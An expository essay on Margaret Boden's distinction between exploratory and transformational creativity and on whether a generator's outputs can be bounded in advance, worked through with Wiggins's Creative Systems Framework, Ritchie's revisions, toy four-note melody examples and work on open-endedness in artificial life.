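# Exploratory and Transformational Creativity, and Whether a Generator's Outputs Can Be Bounded in Advance

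## What are exploratory and transformational creativity, and what would it mean to bound a generator?

Exploratory creativity means finding new and valuable things within an established style of thinking, such as a new sonnet or a new idea in a chess opening. Transformational creativity means changing the style itself, so that things it used to exclude become possible. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025) drew the distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990, second edition 2004), a book about how human creativity works and how computer programs might help explain it. Researchers in computational creativity, the field that tries to build creative programs, took many of their basic terms from her.

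The distinction between exploratory and transformational creativity bears on whether anyone can say, before a generator starts, what it will never produce. This seems easier for a program that only searches within a fixed style than for one that can rewrite the style, but whether it is easier depends a good deal on what counts as a style and what counts as changing it.

### Three kinds of creativity

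For Boden, an idea or artefact is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She called it psychological creativity, or P-creativity, when the idea is new to the person who has it. If nobody in history had the idea before, as far as anyone knows, it is also historically creative, or H-creative.

Boden's example is Alan Turing, who applied for a fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, in 1934 with a refinement of a known theorem in statistics. A Scandinavian mathematician had just published the same refinement. The college gave Turing the fellowship anyway, and she thinks it was right to, because he had worked the result out for himself and would probably work out others. Explaining how a mind or a machine gets an idea therefore means studying P-creativity. P-creativity is also the relevant kind for studying limits, since whether a program can produce a certain proof does not depend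 on whether someone published it a century ago.

Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, each surprising in a different sense. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve. The result is surprising because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. Exploratory creativity produces something people hadn't realized a familiar style allowed. Transformational creativity shocks people with an idea that had seemed impossible.

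Exploratory and transformational creativity both act on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought that some group shares. Examples include tonal harmony, the sonnet, a national cuisine and a theory of molecules. Rules generate the space roughly as a grammar generates sentences, so the space includes everything that follows the rules, even things nobody has produced yet. Some spaces are so small that people have covered them completely, as with noughts and crosses, where every possible move has been made many times. Chess has a finite number of possible moves, but far too many for anyone to go through.

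Exploring a space can still be impressive. Dickens described Scrooge with seven adjectives in a row before "sinner". English grammar had always allowed this, but Boden suspects that many readers had never noticed. She compares it to turning off the motorway onto a lane that was on the map all along. She says most professional artists and scientists spend nearly all their time on this kind of exploration.

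*Précis of The creative mind* (1994), Boden's summary of the book for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, uses a two-way split instead. "Improbabilist" creativity produces valuable new combinations of familiar ideas, and "impossibilist" creativity produces ideas that could not have arisen before within the space concerned. The précis classes both exploration and transformation as impossibilist, while the book says that exploration alone cannot produce impossibilist ideas. The three-way version is clearer, and in it only transformation produces them.

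"Impossible" here means that a generator's rules cannot produce the output. A program with an English dictionary and a grammar could produce "An antelope eats with a spoon", even if nobody is likely to want that sentence. It could not produce "priest conspiration sprug", because no rule of English grammar generates that string. Boden points out that one can often prove this kind of impossibility formally, which connects her theory of creativity to the question of limits.

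### Kekulé's ring and Schoenberg's key

Boden's favourite example of transformation is the structure of benzene. In 1865 organic chemists believed that all organic molecules had a string of carbon atoms as their backbone, a theory the German chemist August Kekulé had put forward some years before. A carbon atom can form four bonds and a hydrogen atom one. Chemists measured which elements a compound contained, and in what proportions, and then looked for a string that fitted. This worked for ethyl alcohol and many compounds like it.

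It did not work for benzene, which has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. In a string of six carbons, each of the two end atoms has three bonds to spare and each of the four inner atoms has two, so the string should carry fourteen hydrogens. Double or triple bonds between the carbons would reduce that number, but then chlorine atoms should have attached at those bonds, and in the test tube they didn't.

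Kekulé later described dozing by the fire and seeing rows of atoms twist like snakes until one seized its own tail, which gave him the idea of a ring. As Boden points out, the ring alone does not solve the problem. Each carbon would have two neighbours and two spare bonds, so the molecule would hold twelve hydrogens, six more than benzene has. Kekulé also had to suppose that three of the six links were double bonds. Since all six carbons behaved alike, he proposed that the single and double bonds kept changing places.

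Nobody knows how Kekulé came up with the benzene ring. Boden suggests several ways he could have, including simply dropping the rule that molecules must be strings. On her account, the idea is transformational because a chemist who kept to that rule could never have reached it, however long they searched. Dropping the rule opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry (the study of benzene and its relatives). Most of the other rules stayed. Carbon still had four bonds and hydrogen one, and Kekulé used both facts to work out the details.

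The change in her main artistic example took longer. A piece of tonal music starts in a home key and must return to it. Composers spent centuries finding out how far they could stray in between. An early Mozart sonata might change key once, to a closely related one. By the time of Brahms and Chopin, the key could change between phrases or even within them, but the piece still had to return to the home key. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the home key altogether in the first decade of the twentieth century. He went on to invent other kinds of rules, for instance that a piece should use every note of the chromatic scale.

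The musical case is less clear-cut than the chemical one, because composers had stretched the rules so far before breaking them. Boden accepted in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that any change of rule, however trivial, makes something newly possible, so someone must judge which changes are deep enough to count as transformational.

### What a bound is

A generator is any process, human or machine, that produces artefacts, such as a composer, a chess program or a language model. Its reachable set, or output space, is everything it could produce. A bound is a set, stated before the generator runs, that is guaranteed to contain the whole reachable set. It may be larger than the reachable set, so it can be stated without knowing the reachable set exactly.

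This makes bounds easy to state. For example, everything a text-writing program produces is a string of characters, but that bound is useless. A useful bound is tight enough to exclude the outputs one wants excluded, so its usefulness depends on one's concerns. Knowing that a chess program makes only legal moves is useful to a tournament organiser, but not to an opponent who hopes to rule out losing.

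*The Creative Mind* gives a small but complete example, a children's game that Boden adapted from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A child makes necklaces from blue, red and white beads. Suppose she starts with a ready-made necklace that has some number *x* of blue beads, then a red bead, one blue bead, a white bead and *x* + 1 blue beads. She may make a new necklace by copying one she already has and adding two blue beads, one between the red and the white and one after the white. She may repeat this as often as she likes.

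Before she has strung anything, one can prove something about every necklace she will ever make. The starting necklace has *x* + 1 blue beads before the white bead and *x* + 1 after it. Each move adds one on either side. After *n* moves there are *x* + 1 + *n* on both sides, so the two sides always balance. Read the red bead as a plus sign and the white bead as an equals sign, and every necklace is a correct sum:

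*x* + (1 + *n*) = *x* + 1 + *n*

The set of balanced necklaces is therefore a bound, and a useful one for ruling out 2 + 2 = 5. The child also can't make a sum with three terms, such as 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because no move adds a red bead. With enough beads and string, the child could keep making new necklaces forever, so a reachable set can be infinite and still have a bound.

How the generator works inside also doesn't matter, as long as the results are the same. Boden mentions two ways of listing the square numbers. One is to multiply each number by itself, and the other is to keep adding the next odd number (1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5). One method might run much faster on a computer, but both produce the same list, so any bound on what one can produce also applies to the other.

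Then the child in Boden's story asks for subtraction, which needs a new rule for making necklaces. The proof covered only the old rule, so someone has to check whether the two sides still balance under the new one.

All of this assumes that there are rules. The philosopher Terry Dartnall, reviewing the second edition in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds* (2005), complained that Boden never quite defines a conceptual space. As far as he could tell, it is the set of structures that a system generates by combining basic elements according to rules. He doubted that this fits a potter shaping a lump of clay, who doesn't assemble the pot from elements.

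Boden partly concedes this in the book, where she says that spaces in real minds are idealisations that become exact only when someone has to put them into a program. A proof of the necklace kind is therefore mostly impossible for human potters and composers, because nobody has a full list of their rules. It is more feasible for programs, which contain explicit instructions, but these need not be instructions about pots or sonnets, and it may be hard to work out what they exclude.

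### Bounding, predicting and limiting effects

Predicting a generator's next output is a different task from bounding its outputs, and usually a harder one. Before the chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, anyone could have guaranteed that all its moves would be legal. But one move looked so unlike a computer's that Kasparov, Boden reports, accused the scientists behind it of cheating. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written in the 1950s, learned to beat Samuel. A computer can do only what its program enables it to do, as Boden puts it, but the programmer may have had no idea that the program enabled a particular result.

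It is also possible to predict one of a generator's outputs without being able to bound the rest. For example, a teacher may be fairly sure that a bright pupil will find a certain proof this term but have no way to bound what else the pupil will think of.

Limiting the effects of outputs is a separate problem. Boden describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which researchers used a genetic algorithm to look for a circuit that would oscillate. The algorithm made random changes to candidate designs and kept the best ones, and the researchers ran it on physical hardware instead of in simulation. The winning circuit was a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. Its behaviour also depended on the order in which the switches on the board had been set, and on a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench.

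The algorithm's outputs were arrangements of components and switches, and the team could have described the full range of them in advance. That description would not have mentioned the monitor or the soldering iron. To get from a bound on outputs to a bound on effects, one also needs to know about the surroundings in which the outputs end up. For example, the rules of chess limited the moves Deep Blue could play but not how Kasparov would react to them.

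### The claim that only exploratory generators can be bounded

Boden's distinction invites a simple claim about all this: exploratory generators can be bounded before they run, and transformational ones cannot.

The case for it is good. If the rules of a space stay fixed, someone can inspect them beforehand and prove something about every output they allow, as with the necklaces, even if the space is far too big to list. If the generator can change the rules, no fixed set remains to inspect, and whatever was proved at the start holds only until the first change. On Boden's definition, an idea is transformational precisely when the old rules excluded it, so every successful transformation breaks a bound derived from those rules. If a chemist in 1864 had worked out every molecule allowed by the string theory of molecules, Kekulé's benzene would have fallen outside that bound a year later.

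The AI researcher Alan Bundy, commenting on Boden's essay in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), illustrated the distinction with rugby. Players look for new tactics within the rules, while the International Rugby Board keeps revising the rules to make the game faster or safer. Someone who knows this season's rules can say which moves a referee will not allow, but only until the board changes the rules.

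*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) cites the view that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, meaning roughly that it could produce new things indefinitely. If that is true, and if continuing to produce new things requires a system to change its own conceptual space, then nobody could say in advance what such a system will never produce.

Either half of the claim could be false even if the other is true. Some fixed spaces may allow no useful bound because their rules are too hard to reason about, even when written down in full. And it may be possible to bound some generators that change their rules, because the changes can themselves follow rules. The rugby board has rules about how it may change the rules of the game, and a program that rewrites itself starts with instructions for doing so. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, who formalized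 Boden's theory, treated transformation as exploration one level up, in a space whose members are sets of rules.

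## How can the distinction be written down formally?

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and a player's habits determine which of those moves the player will ever consider. Boden's account of conceptual spaces does not distinguish between these two kinds of rule. If a player starts making moves they never made before, it is hard to tell from her account whether the game has changed or only the way they play it.

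Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, restated Boden's theory in terms of sets and functions. Researchers call his version the Creative Systems Framework. It precisely defines exploring a space and changing a space, and it adds the possibility of leaving a space without changing it, for which Boden had no term.

A tiny musical style can show how the framework works. Each melody has four notes, chosen from A, B, C and D, which run from lowest to highest in pitch.

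### The space and its rules

The framework starts with a universe, *U*, which contains everything that anyone could represent. Wiggins needs it because transformation must be able to reach points outside the current conceptual space. If that space already contained everything, exploration could in principle reach any point, and there would be nothing to transform. He makes *U* very large to avoid ruling out ideas that people carry from one field to another by analogy. For the toy style, the relevant part of *U* is the set of all 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 four-note melodies on A, B, C and D.

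*U* also contains unfinished artefacts, down to the empty concept, ⊤, which is like a blank page. In the toy style, these are the 85 melodies with fewer than four notes, including the one with no notes. The counts below exclude them unless stated otherwise.

Rules are written in a language, *L*, the set of all strings of symbols from some alphabet. A rule set is an expression in *L*. An interpreter, ⟦·⟧, turns the expression into a test that scores each member of *U* between 0 and 1, and Wiggins counts a score of 0.5 or more as a pass. The test uses scores because membership of a genre is often a matter of degree, as when one text is more of a story than another.

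The constraint rules, *R*, say what belongs to the style. Applying them to the universe gives the conceptual space:

*C* = ⟦*R*⟧(*U*)

Suppose *R* forbids any note from following itself. Then B–C–B–D belongs to the style, but B–B–C–D does not. The first note can be any of four and each later note any of three, so the conceptual space *C* (italic, to distinguish it from the note C) contains 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 melodies.

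The evaluation rules, *E*, use the same kind of test to pick out the valuable artefacts. Boden separated membership from value less strictly. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, point out that she defined a conceptual space partly as a way of thinking that some group values, which suggests that everything in it has value. Wiggins's version allows for a bad sonnet and for a valuable artefact that is not a sonnet. He thinks transformation depends on the second possibility. Chemists judged Kekulé's ring by whether it explained the measurements, a test that applied equally to strings and rings. If they had valued only strings, they could not have recognised the ring as an improvement.

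For the toy style, let *E* select melodies that begin and end on the same note. *C* contains 24 of these, including A–C–B–A.

### What a particular generator can reach

The traversal rules, *T*, describe how one generator works. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a hymn tune at sight in the style of Bach, with a student struggling to do it for the first time. Both follow the same *R* but have very different *T*s.

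The generator keeps an agenda, an ordered list of concepts to work on next. The function ⟪*R*, *T*, *E*⟫ takes one agenda and returns the next. It may combine several items instead of extending one at a time. The function includes *R* and *E* so that the generator can consult the style and its own preferences as it works, but the generator doesn't have to.

*A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012) uses a real program, the poetry generator McGonagall, as an example. Its grammar corresponds to *R*, and its scores for rhythm and for closeness to an intended meaning correspond to *E*. Its search method, a genetic algorithm working from an ordered list of candidate poems, corresponds to *T*.

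In the toy style, suppose *T* lets the generator start on any note and then move one step up or down the scale each time. Applying *T* to the empty concept gives A, B, C and D. Applying it again gives six two-note fragments: A–B, B–A, B–C, C–B, C–D and D–C. A third application gives ten three-note fragments, and a fourth gives sixteen complete melodies, where the generator stops.

The reachable set is everything that turns up along the way:

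⟪*R*, *T*, *E*⟫◇({⊤})

The diamond is an instruction to apply the function any number of times, starting from zero, and collect all the results.

So this generator can produce 16 of the 108 melodies in its style. It will never produce A–C–B–A, even though *R* allows it, because moving from A to C requires a leap. Boden's single set of rules could not express that a melody can be acceptable in a style but out of reach for a particular composer.

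### Changing R and changing T

A generator can be transformed by changing either of its two sets of rules. Changing *R* is Boden's transformational creativity because it changes what counts as an acceptable artefact, whereas changing *T* affects only what one creator can do.

Suppose we let the stepwise generator move by two steps as well as one. It can then reach 66 melodies instead of 16. It couldn't produce the fifty new ones before, but they were all already in *C*, because a two-step move never repeats a note.

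*A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019), which presents a revised version of the framework, describes medieval church music as one conceptual space, that of modal music. Tenth-century composers used only a small part of it, mostly single melodies or melodies over a drone. Three- and four-part harmony began to appear in the twelfth century and true polyphony in the fourteenth. Wiggins suggests, only as a simplified illustration, that the composers of all these centuries were using new techniques to explore the same space.

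Changing *R* may not change what a generator produces. If the community drops its ban on repeated notes, *C* grows from 108 melodies to 256, but the stepwise generator still produces the same 16 because its *T* does not refer to the ban.

A change to *R* affects the output only if *T* uses *R*. For example, another generator might try both steps and held notes (repeats of the same note) but discard any fragment that *R* forbids. Under the old rules it also reaches 16 melodies, and without the ban it reaches 68, with *T* unchanged. Ritchie keeps the norms as an input to the search partly to allow for cases like this.

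Wiggins used the separation to question Boden's view that transformation is the deeper kind of creativity. A new *R* might admit just one more artefact, say A–A–A–A, which might be worthless, while someone who changes no rules might find a masterpiece in an obscure part of the existing space. He also accepted that an outside observer often could not tell whether someone had changed the rules or searched the existing space.

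### Uninspiration and aberration

Boden seems to assume that a generator either stays inside its space or changes it deliberately. Wiggins lists several ways in which a generator might do neither.

Uninspiration is a generator's inability to find anything of value, and Wiggins distinguishes three causes. In hopeless uninspiration, the universe contains nothing valuable, as when a listener to the toy melodies likes only F sharps. In conceptual uninspiration, *U* contains valuable things but *C* does not, as when the listener likes only repeated notes. In generative uninspiration, the generator's technique never reaches anything valuable.

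The stepwise generator has this last problem. Three moves of one step can never return it to its starting note, so none of its melodies begin and end on the same note. Once it learns to leap, 12 of its 66 melodies do, such as A–B–C–A.

Suppose the generator learns to hold notes instead of learning to leap. Each move is now a step or a repeat. It reaches 68 melodies, of which 16 are the old ones. The other 52 contain at least one repeated note, so they break *R*. Wiggins calls this aberration. It occurs whenever the following set is not empty:

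⟪*R*, *T*, *E*⟫◇({⊤}) \ ⟦*R*⟧(*U*)

The backslash means "minus", so this is everything the generator can reach, minus everything the style allows. (The formula follows Wiggins and Forth (2018), in *Computational Creativity and Live Algorithms*; the 2006 paper has *R* and *T* the other way round.)

*T* changed here, but the rules of the space did not. Even the change to *T* was unnecessary, because a generator that could hold notes from the start would reach the same 68 melodies.

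Aberration comes in three forms, depending on how much of the result has value:

- It is perfect if all the aberrant artefacts are valuable. This would be so for a listener who likes any melody without leaps, since none of the 52 contains one.
- It is productive if only some of them are. With the *E* used so far, 22 of the 52 begin and end on the same note, such as A–A–B–A, and the other 30 do not.
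- It is pointless if none of them are. A listener who wants to hear all four notes gets nothing from the 52, because a four-note melody with a repeat has room for at most three different notes.

Wiggins recommends a different response to each kind of aberration. After perfect aberration, it makes sense to widen *R* to admit the new artefacts. After pointless aberration, the generator should change its *T* to stop producing such artefacts. Productive aberration calls for both, so here *R* would expand to admit the 22 good melodies and *T* would change to avoid the other 30. Widening *R* may take persuasion, because *R* usually stands for an agreement among many people. Wiggins chose the disapproving word "aberration" to reflect how people often react to changes to an accepted style.

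Wiggins and Forth apply this to live coding, in which a musician performs by writing and altering a program while it plays. In their example, *R* covers the music the performer can imagine, and *T* includes whatever her program can generate. Aberration happens when the program plays something she had not imagined. She will want to broaden her idea of what live-coded music can be if she likes all of this unimagined music, and to rewrite the program if she likes none of it. Aberration is quite ordinary on this account, because it requires only a program whose author has not foreseen everything it can do.

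### The reachable set is what needs a bound

The three generators compare as follows, with *R* forbidding repeats throughout.

| Moves allowed | Melodies reached | Inside *C* | Outside *C* | Begin and end on the same note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One or two steps | 66 | 66 | 0 | 12 |
| One step or a held note | 68 | 16 | 52 | 22 |

A bound on a generator's outputs has to contain the reachable set. The conceptual space *C* does so only if *T* never leads outside *C*, which has to be shown for the particular *T*. The claim that only exploratory generators can be bounded is appealing largely because it treats *C* as the bound.

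The bound is easy to show for the first two generators, because every move they can make changes the note, so they never play the same note twice in a row. This argument still works after the generator learns to leap, so a bound can hold through a change of *T*. It can also hold through a change of *R*, since the stepwise generator stays within the old 108 melodies after the community drops its ban. The generator that holds notes, however, breaks the ban while it is still in force. Whether a generator changes the rules of its space is therefore a separate question from whether it stays within them.

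Checking each artefact against *R* and discarding the failures makes *C* a bound on the output, provided that the check works. Wiggins is wary of training *T* to match *R* too closely, because that might restrict what the generator can create. He also argues that if *C* is finite, a generator that never strays outside it, and whose rules never change spontaneously, must eventually run out of new things to make. In the toy style that would happen after 108 melodies at most. This is less of a concern in chess, which has too many possible games to exhaust in practice.

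Some descriptions make it impossible to leave the space. Lahikainen and colleagues applied the framework to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards which action to take in each situation. They listed eleven ways to do this and worked through three. In one of these, the artefacts are the states the agent can be in, and *C* is the set of all of them. Learning changes the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and so changes *T*, but it cannot take the agent outside *C* because there are no other states.

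*C* is then a guaranteed bound, but perhaps not a useful one, because it also contains any states the agent should avoid. The three researchers saw a different drawback, that an agent unable to change its set of states can never perform Boden's kind of transformation, however much it learns.

If *R* does not determine what a generator produces, the framework may not need it. Luke and Cronin (2026) leave it out in *Transformation Is All You Need*. They argue that the benzene ring was never invalid for Kekulé, only so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. In their model, a creator has a topology, which gives the probability of discovering each artefact given the ones already known. Transformation means finding a new topology that makes different artefacts likely.

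This is a plausible description of how people get unstuck, but it has an odd consequence for bounds. The reachable set grows only when an artefact's probability rises from zero, so a transformation that raises the chance of finding some artefact from one in a billion to one in ten makes a great practical difference but leaves the set unchanged.

Wiggins kept *R* because people need some way to say what kind of thing they are trying to make. *R* is also useful for stating what a bound should achieve. For example, someone who wants a program to write only legal chess moves or only grammatical sentences wants its reachable set to lie inside a particular *C*.

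### Where the search starts and how long it runs

Ritchie reformulated the framework to fix some errors and fill gaps. He describes a system with four components: a set of possible artefacts, a measure of how acceptable each one is, a measure of its value, and a search method. These correspond to the relevant part of *U* and to *R*, *E* and *T*. The symbolic language for writing the rules becomes optional, because only the rules' effects matter.

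One of the errors was in the definition of the reachable set. Wiggins's function returns agendas, which are lists of artefacts, so applying it repeatedly and collecting the results gives a set of lists. Ritchie adds a step that takes the artefacts out of the lists.

Ritchie also lets the search start from any set of artefacts, whereas Wiggins always starts from the empty concept. If the stepwise generator has to start from the single note A, it can complete only three melodies: A–B–A–B, A–B–C–B and A–B–C–D. If it starts from the fragment A–A instead, it can produce A–A–B–A and A–A–B–C, both of which break *R*. It still moves only by step, but the proof that it never repeats a note relied on the generator producing the whole melody. Ritchie therefore requires the starting set to include every item that the search might use but does not produce, and a bound has to account for the same items.

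His other addition is the set of artefacts reachable within a given number of steps. If the stepwise generator no longer has to stop at four notes, its reachable set is infinite, but in ten steps it can produce only 748 melodies, each one to ten notes long. Any real program runs for a limited time, so a limit on steps can sometimes provide a useful bound when the rules alone do not.

### Exploration one level up

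Rule sets are expressions in *L*, so changing a rule set means moving from one expression in *L* to another. Wiggins saw that this is also a search, which the same framework can describe with *L* in place of the universe. The search needs a further language for writing rules about rules. Constraint rules in this language determine which expressions are acceptable rule sets, traversal rules determine how to get from one rule set to the next, and evaluation rules determine which rule sets are good. Wiggins calls this the meta-level. On his account, transformational creativity is exploratory creativity at the meta-level, an idea Bundy had suggested informally in 1994.

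Normally, Wiggins says, a new rule set is good if it makes available something new that the old *E* already values, as Kekulé's did.

In the toy style, one can describe a *T* by the sizes of move it allows: 0 for a held note, 1 for a step, 2 for a leap of two and 3 for the leap between A and D. There are 15 ways to choose at least one size, so the meta-level has 15 possible *T*s to explore. Suppose it starts with steps only and tries adding one more size, looking for melodies that begin and end on the same note:

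- Adding the leap of three brings the total to 32 melodies, but none of them begins and ends on the same note.
- Adding the leap of two gives 12 that do.
- Adding held notes gives 22 that do.

A meta-level that only counts these successes will choose held notes, and the generator will start to break *R*. If the meta-level's own constraint rules allow only *T*s that follow *R*, it will choose the leap of two, and the generator will stay inside *C*. So rules one level up can determine whether the melodies stay within bounds. Anyone can list all 15 *T*s in advance, so it may be possible to set a single bound on everything they could produce.

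Ritchie also found that Wiggins's papers describe a meta-level that sorts rule sets into acceptable, valuable and reachable ones, but don't specify how this sorting leads to a particular new generator. Ritchie's meta-level searches over complete systems, each with its own norms, values and search method. He calls a new system a revision of the old one if the two differ and the meta-level can reach the new one from the old. A revision is a transformation only if the norms have changed.

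By this definition, learning to leap is a revision but not a transformation. Admitting A–A–A–A to the style could be a transformation, because Ritchie allows a difference of one artefact to count. He notes that people who think of transformation as radical change might want a stricter definition. He had argued in 2006 that transformation may depend on how one chooses to describe a system.

### Does a creator have to know its own rules?

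Wiggins added the condition that, for true transformational creativity, a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules it is applying. Other researchers have not always kept this condition. He reasoned that searching a space of rule sets requires some way of representing them, so a creator that cannot represent its own rules has nothing to search. He accepted that someone might come across new rules by accident, but he classed that separately as "serendipitous" creativity. He repeated the requirement in his 2019 chapter.

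This makes Boden's favourite example harder to classify. Kekulé meets the condition if he considered the rule that molecules are strings and decided to try dropping it. If the image of a ring came to him by the fire and he adjusted the theory afterwards, his discovery might count as serendipitous, even though the new chemistry would be the same.

The strength of the condition depends on what awareness means. In *Aspects of Self-awareness*, Linkola, Kantosalo and colleagues (2017) divide awareness into two abilities, monitoring some part of oneself and controlling it. Each can be weak or strong. For instance, a program that writes metaphors might monitor which pairs of things it compares, detect that its method of choosing them works badly, and adjust the weights in that method. On their account, a program that can monitor and adjust its own generator in this way has the ability to transform.

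Awareness in this sense does not require anything like consciousness, and one can look for it in a program's design. However, Linkola and colleagues say that the model works poorly for systems where creativity emerges from many simple parts interacting and no part has an overview of the rest.

Wiggins later co-wrote a definition without the condition. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) describes a learner that meets a series of artefacts and, after each one, guesses the rules behind them. An artefact is transformative if it changes the guess. For example, someone who has heard a hundred melodies without repeats may guess that *R* forbids repeats, then hear A–A–B–C and have to revise that guess. The learner doesn't need to know that it is following rules or that it has changed them.

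The definition is perhaps too easy to satisfy. One of the paper's examples is a learner whose guess depends only on how many artefacts it has seen. Its guess changes with every artefact, even a repeated one, so every artefact transforms the learner even though it never learns anything. Another learner adds a note to its guess recording its confidence. The guess counts as different whenever the note changes, even if it still describes the same conceptual space.

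A bound has to cover accidental changes as well as deliberate ones, even though there may be good reasons to give a creator more credit for the deliberate ones. If one program rewrites its *T* at random and another selects each change carefully, but both can arrive at the same *T*s, they can also produce the same melodies.

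## Is transformation a property of the generator or of the description?

The stepwise generator that learned to leap did not transform its style, because *R* forbade only repeated notes. But a listener who inferred the style from the generator's first sixteen melodies might have written a stricter *R* that allowed only moves of one step. Her rules would exclude the fifty new melodies, so the style would have to change to admit them. A more generous listener might count all 256 four-note melodies as part of the style, and then no four-note melody could be transformational. The generator and the 66 melodies it can reach are the same in all three cases.

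Ritchie raised this kind of difficulty in 2006, when he set out what a conceptual space would need to be and asked how an experiment might refute the idea that the highest creativity comes from transforming one. He concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague for anyone to test claims about them, but he didn't think this should stop people from writing creative programs.

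Boden always treated transformation as relative, and in her essay for the National Humanities Center it is relative to the conceptual spaces in the creator's mind. Dartnall quoted her as saying that anyone who calls an idea creative in the transformational sense must identify the principles that made it impossible. He also pointed out that whether an idea counts as transformational depends heavily on which principles are chosen. *Hamlet* belongs to the space of everything one can write with English words and grammar, so Shakespeare only explored that space. Dartnall and Boden agreed that this is an unhelpful description of *Hamlet*, but Dartnall could not find a better space set out in her book.

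### Models and meta-models

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems to study how life works, have a similar problem. They want to know whether a system is open-ended, and the answer depends on what counts as new. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, made the dependence on a description explicit. They define novelty relative to a model of the system and a meta-model, which supplies the concepts for building the model, much as the key to a map lists the symbols used to draw it. This gives three kinds of novelty:

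- Variation fits the existing model, as when a finch's beak gets longer.
- Innovation changes the model but not the concepts behind it, as when a new species joins an ecosystem.
- Emergence requires a new concept and so changes the meta-model, as when single cells first form a multicellular animal.

The same event can count as variation or innovation, depending on the model. If a species dies out, a modeller can set its population to zero, which is variation, or delete the species from the model, which is innovation. The arrival of a new species requires no change to a model that already includes it. Changing a variable from 4 to 0.5 is innovation if the model allows only whole numbers for that variable, but variation if it allows fractions.

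Software usually has at least two models. An engineering model specifies what the programmer wants to build, and a scientific model describes what observers see when the program runs. *Open-Endedness* (Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule updates every cell according to the state of its neighbours. Observers noticed that some patterns, which they called gliders, travel across the grid. Gliders are an emergent novelty in the scientific model, but the engineering model still contains only cells.

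A ten-by-ten grid in the Game of Life has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and it had the same number before anyone noticed a glider. Discovering the glider therefore doesn't change a bound stated in terms of cells, but it does show that a list of "everything that happens in the Game of Life" is incomplete if the person who compiled it had never seen one.

Some descriptions affect what happens. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a storm that meets the legal definition of a hurricane. Physically, the storm is just a large pattern in the air, but as a legal entity it has a name and triggers the release of reconstruction money, which may pay for dykes and canals that reshape the coast.

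Chemists similarly used the string theory of molecules to decide which structures to try. When a generator uses its own description in this way, changing the description also changes the generator. This is probably the best argument for treating transformation as a real event rather than just a change in how we describe the generator. The argument does not apply to the strict *R* that the listener wrote down, because the generator never used it.

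### Legs, wings and the laws of physics

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adapted the three kinds of novelty and gave them names closer to Boden's. His examples include virtual creatures, simulated animals whose bodies and movements evolve inside a computer:

- A creature with limbs of a new length is an exploratory novelty, because the model already has a place for limb length.
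- A creature that walks on legs, when all earlier ones moved like snakes, is an expansive novelty. The model has to change, but the meta-model may already contain the concept of moving forwards over land.
- A creature that flies, when all earlier ones stayed on the ground, is a transformational novelty, because flight is a new concept.

A system has exploratory, expansive or transformational open-endedness if it keeps producing useful novelties of that kind. Taylor calls the examples of each kind "potential" because their classification depends on the model. For example, someone whose meta-model began with a general concept of locomotion, on land or in the air, could class flight as expansive.

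Taylor also chose a different baseline. Banzhaf and colleagues compare each novelty with the current model, which observers keep updating. If a second, unrelated line of creatures starts to fly, flight is no longer a new concept, so they don't count the event as emergence. Taylor compares everything with the model that observers had at the start, so he would count both the first and second appearances of flight as transformational.

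His reason is that each such event opens up new possibilities nearby, whether or not something similar has happened before. He cites Richard Dawkins's example of the first animal with a segmented body. The animal itself may have been unremarkable, but its descendants could vary the segments and evolve new ways of moving.

Transformation is partly a property of the generator. The rules of mutation determine which genomes are one mutation away from those in the population, however anyone describes the resulting animals. But a bound has to cover everything evolution could ever reach, not just what it can reach soon. If every virtual creature grows from a genome of 100 numbers, the genome of the first creature to fly was one of the possible genomes from the beginning. Taylor accepts that a system with a fixed set of possible genomes may still keep producing transformational novelties in behaviour.

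He takes a similar view of nature. If evolution keeps expanding the space of possible organisms, the extra space must come from somewhere, and Taylor answers that it was always there, in the laws of physics and chemistry. Wings would have produced lift before any animal had them. When flight appeared, the range of physically possible organisms stayed the same, and what had to grow was the biologists' model, which had turned out to be deficient. (A computer system might really gain space, he adds, for instance by getting access to the internet.)

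In *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building*, Taylor (2021) points out that physical objects have mechanical, chemical and electrical properties all at once, so something that evolved for one purpose may turn out to serve another. One of his examples is the evolved radio at Sussex, whose components could pick up radio signals all along.

Objects in most simulations have only one kind of property, so surprises like this are rare. The closest example Taylor could suggest was in Tierra, a simulated world of programs that copy themselves. The designer might include an instruction that reads the computer's clock but leave it out of the original program, and a mutation might later introduce it into a descendant. Anyone who had modelled only the original program would have to add a new concept to their model, but the designer could have listed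 the instruction beforehand.

Taylor's argument makes transformation somewhat less mysterious, but it gives little help in finding a useful bound. The set of everything that physics allows contains every future organism, along with nearly everything one might want to rule out.

### Was the ring forbidden or only unlikely?

Luke and Cronin locate transformation in the creator's mind rather than in a community's rules. They treat the benzene ring as unlikely, not forbidden. On their account, transformation happens all the time, for example when an instructor tells a beginner to hold a golf club as if it were a bird. A change of taste doesn't count, because someone who comes to like ideas they used to reject must already have been able to think of them.

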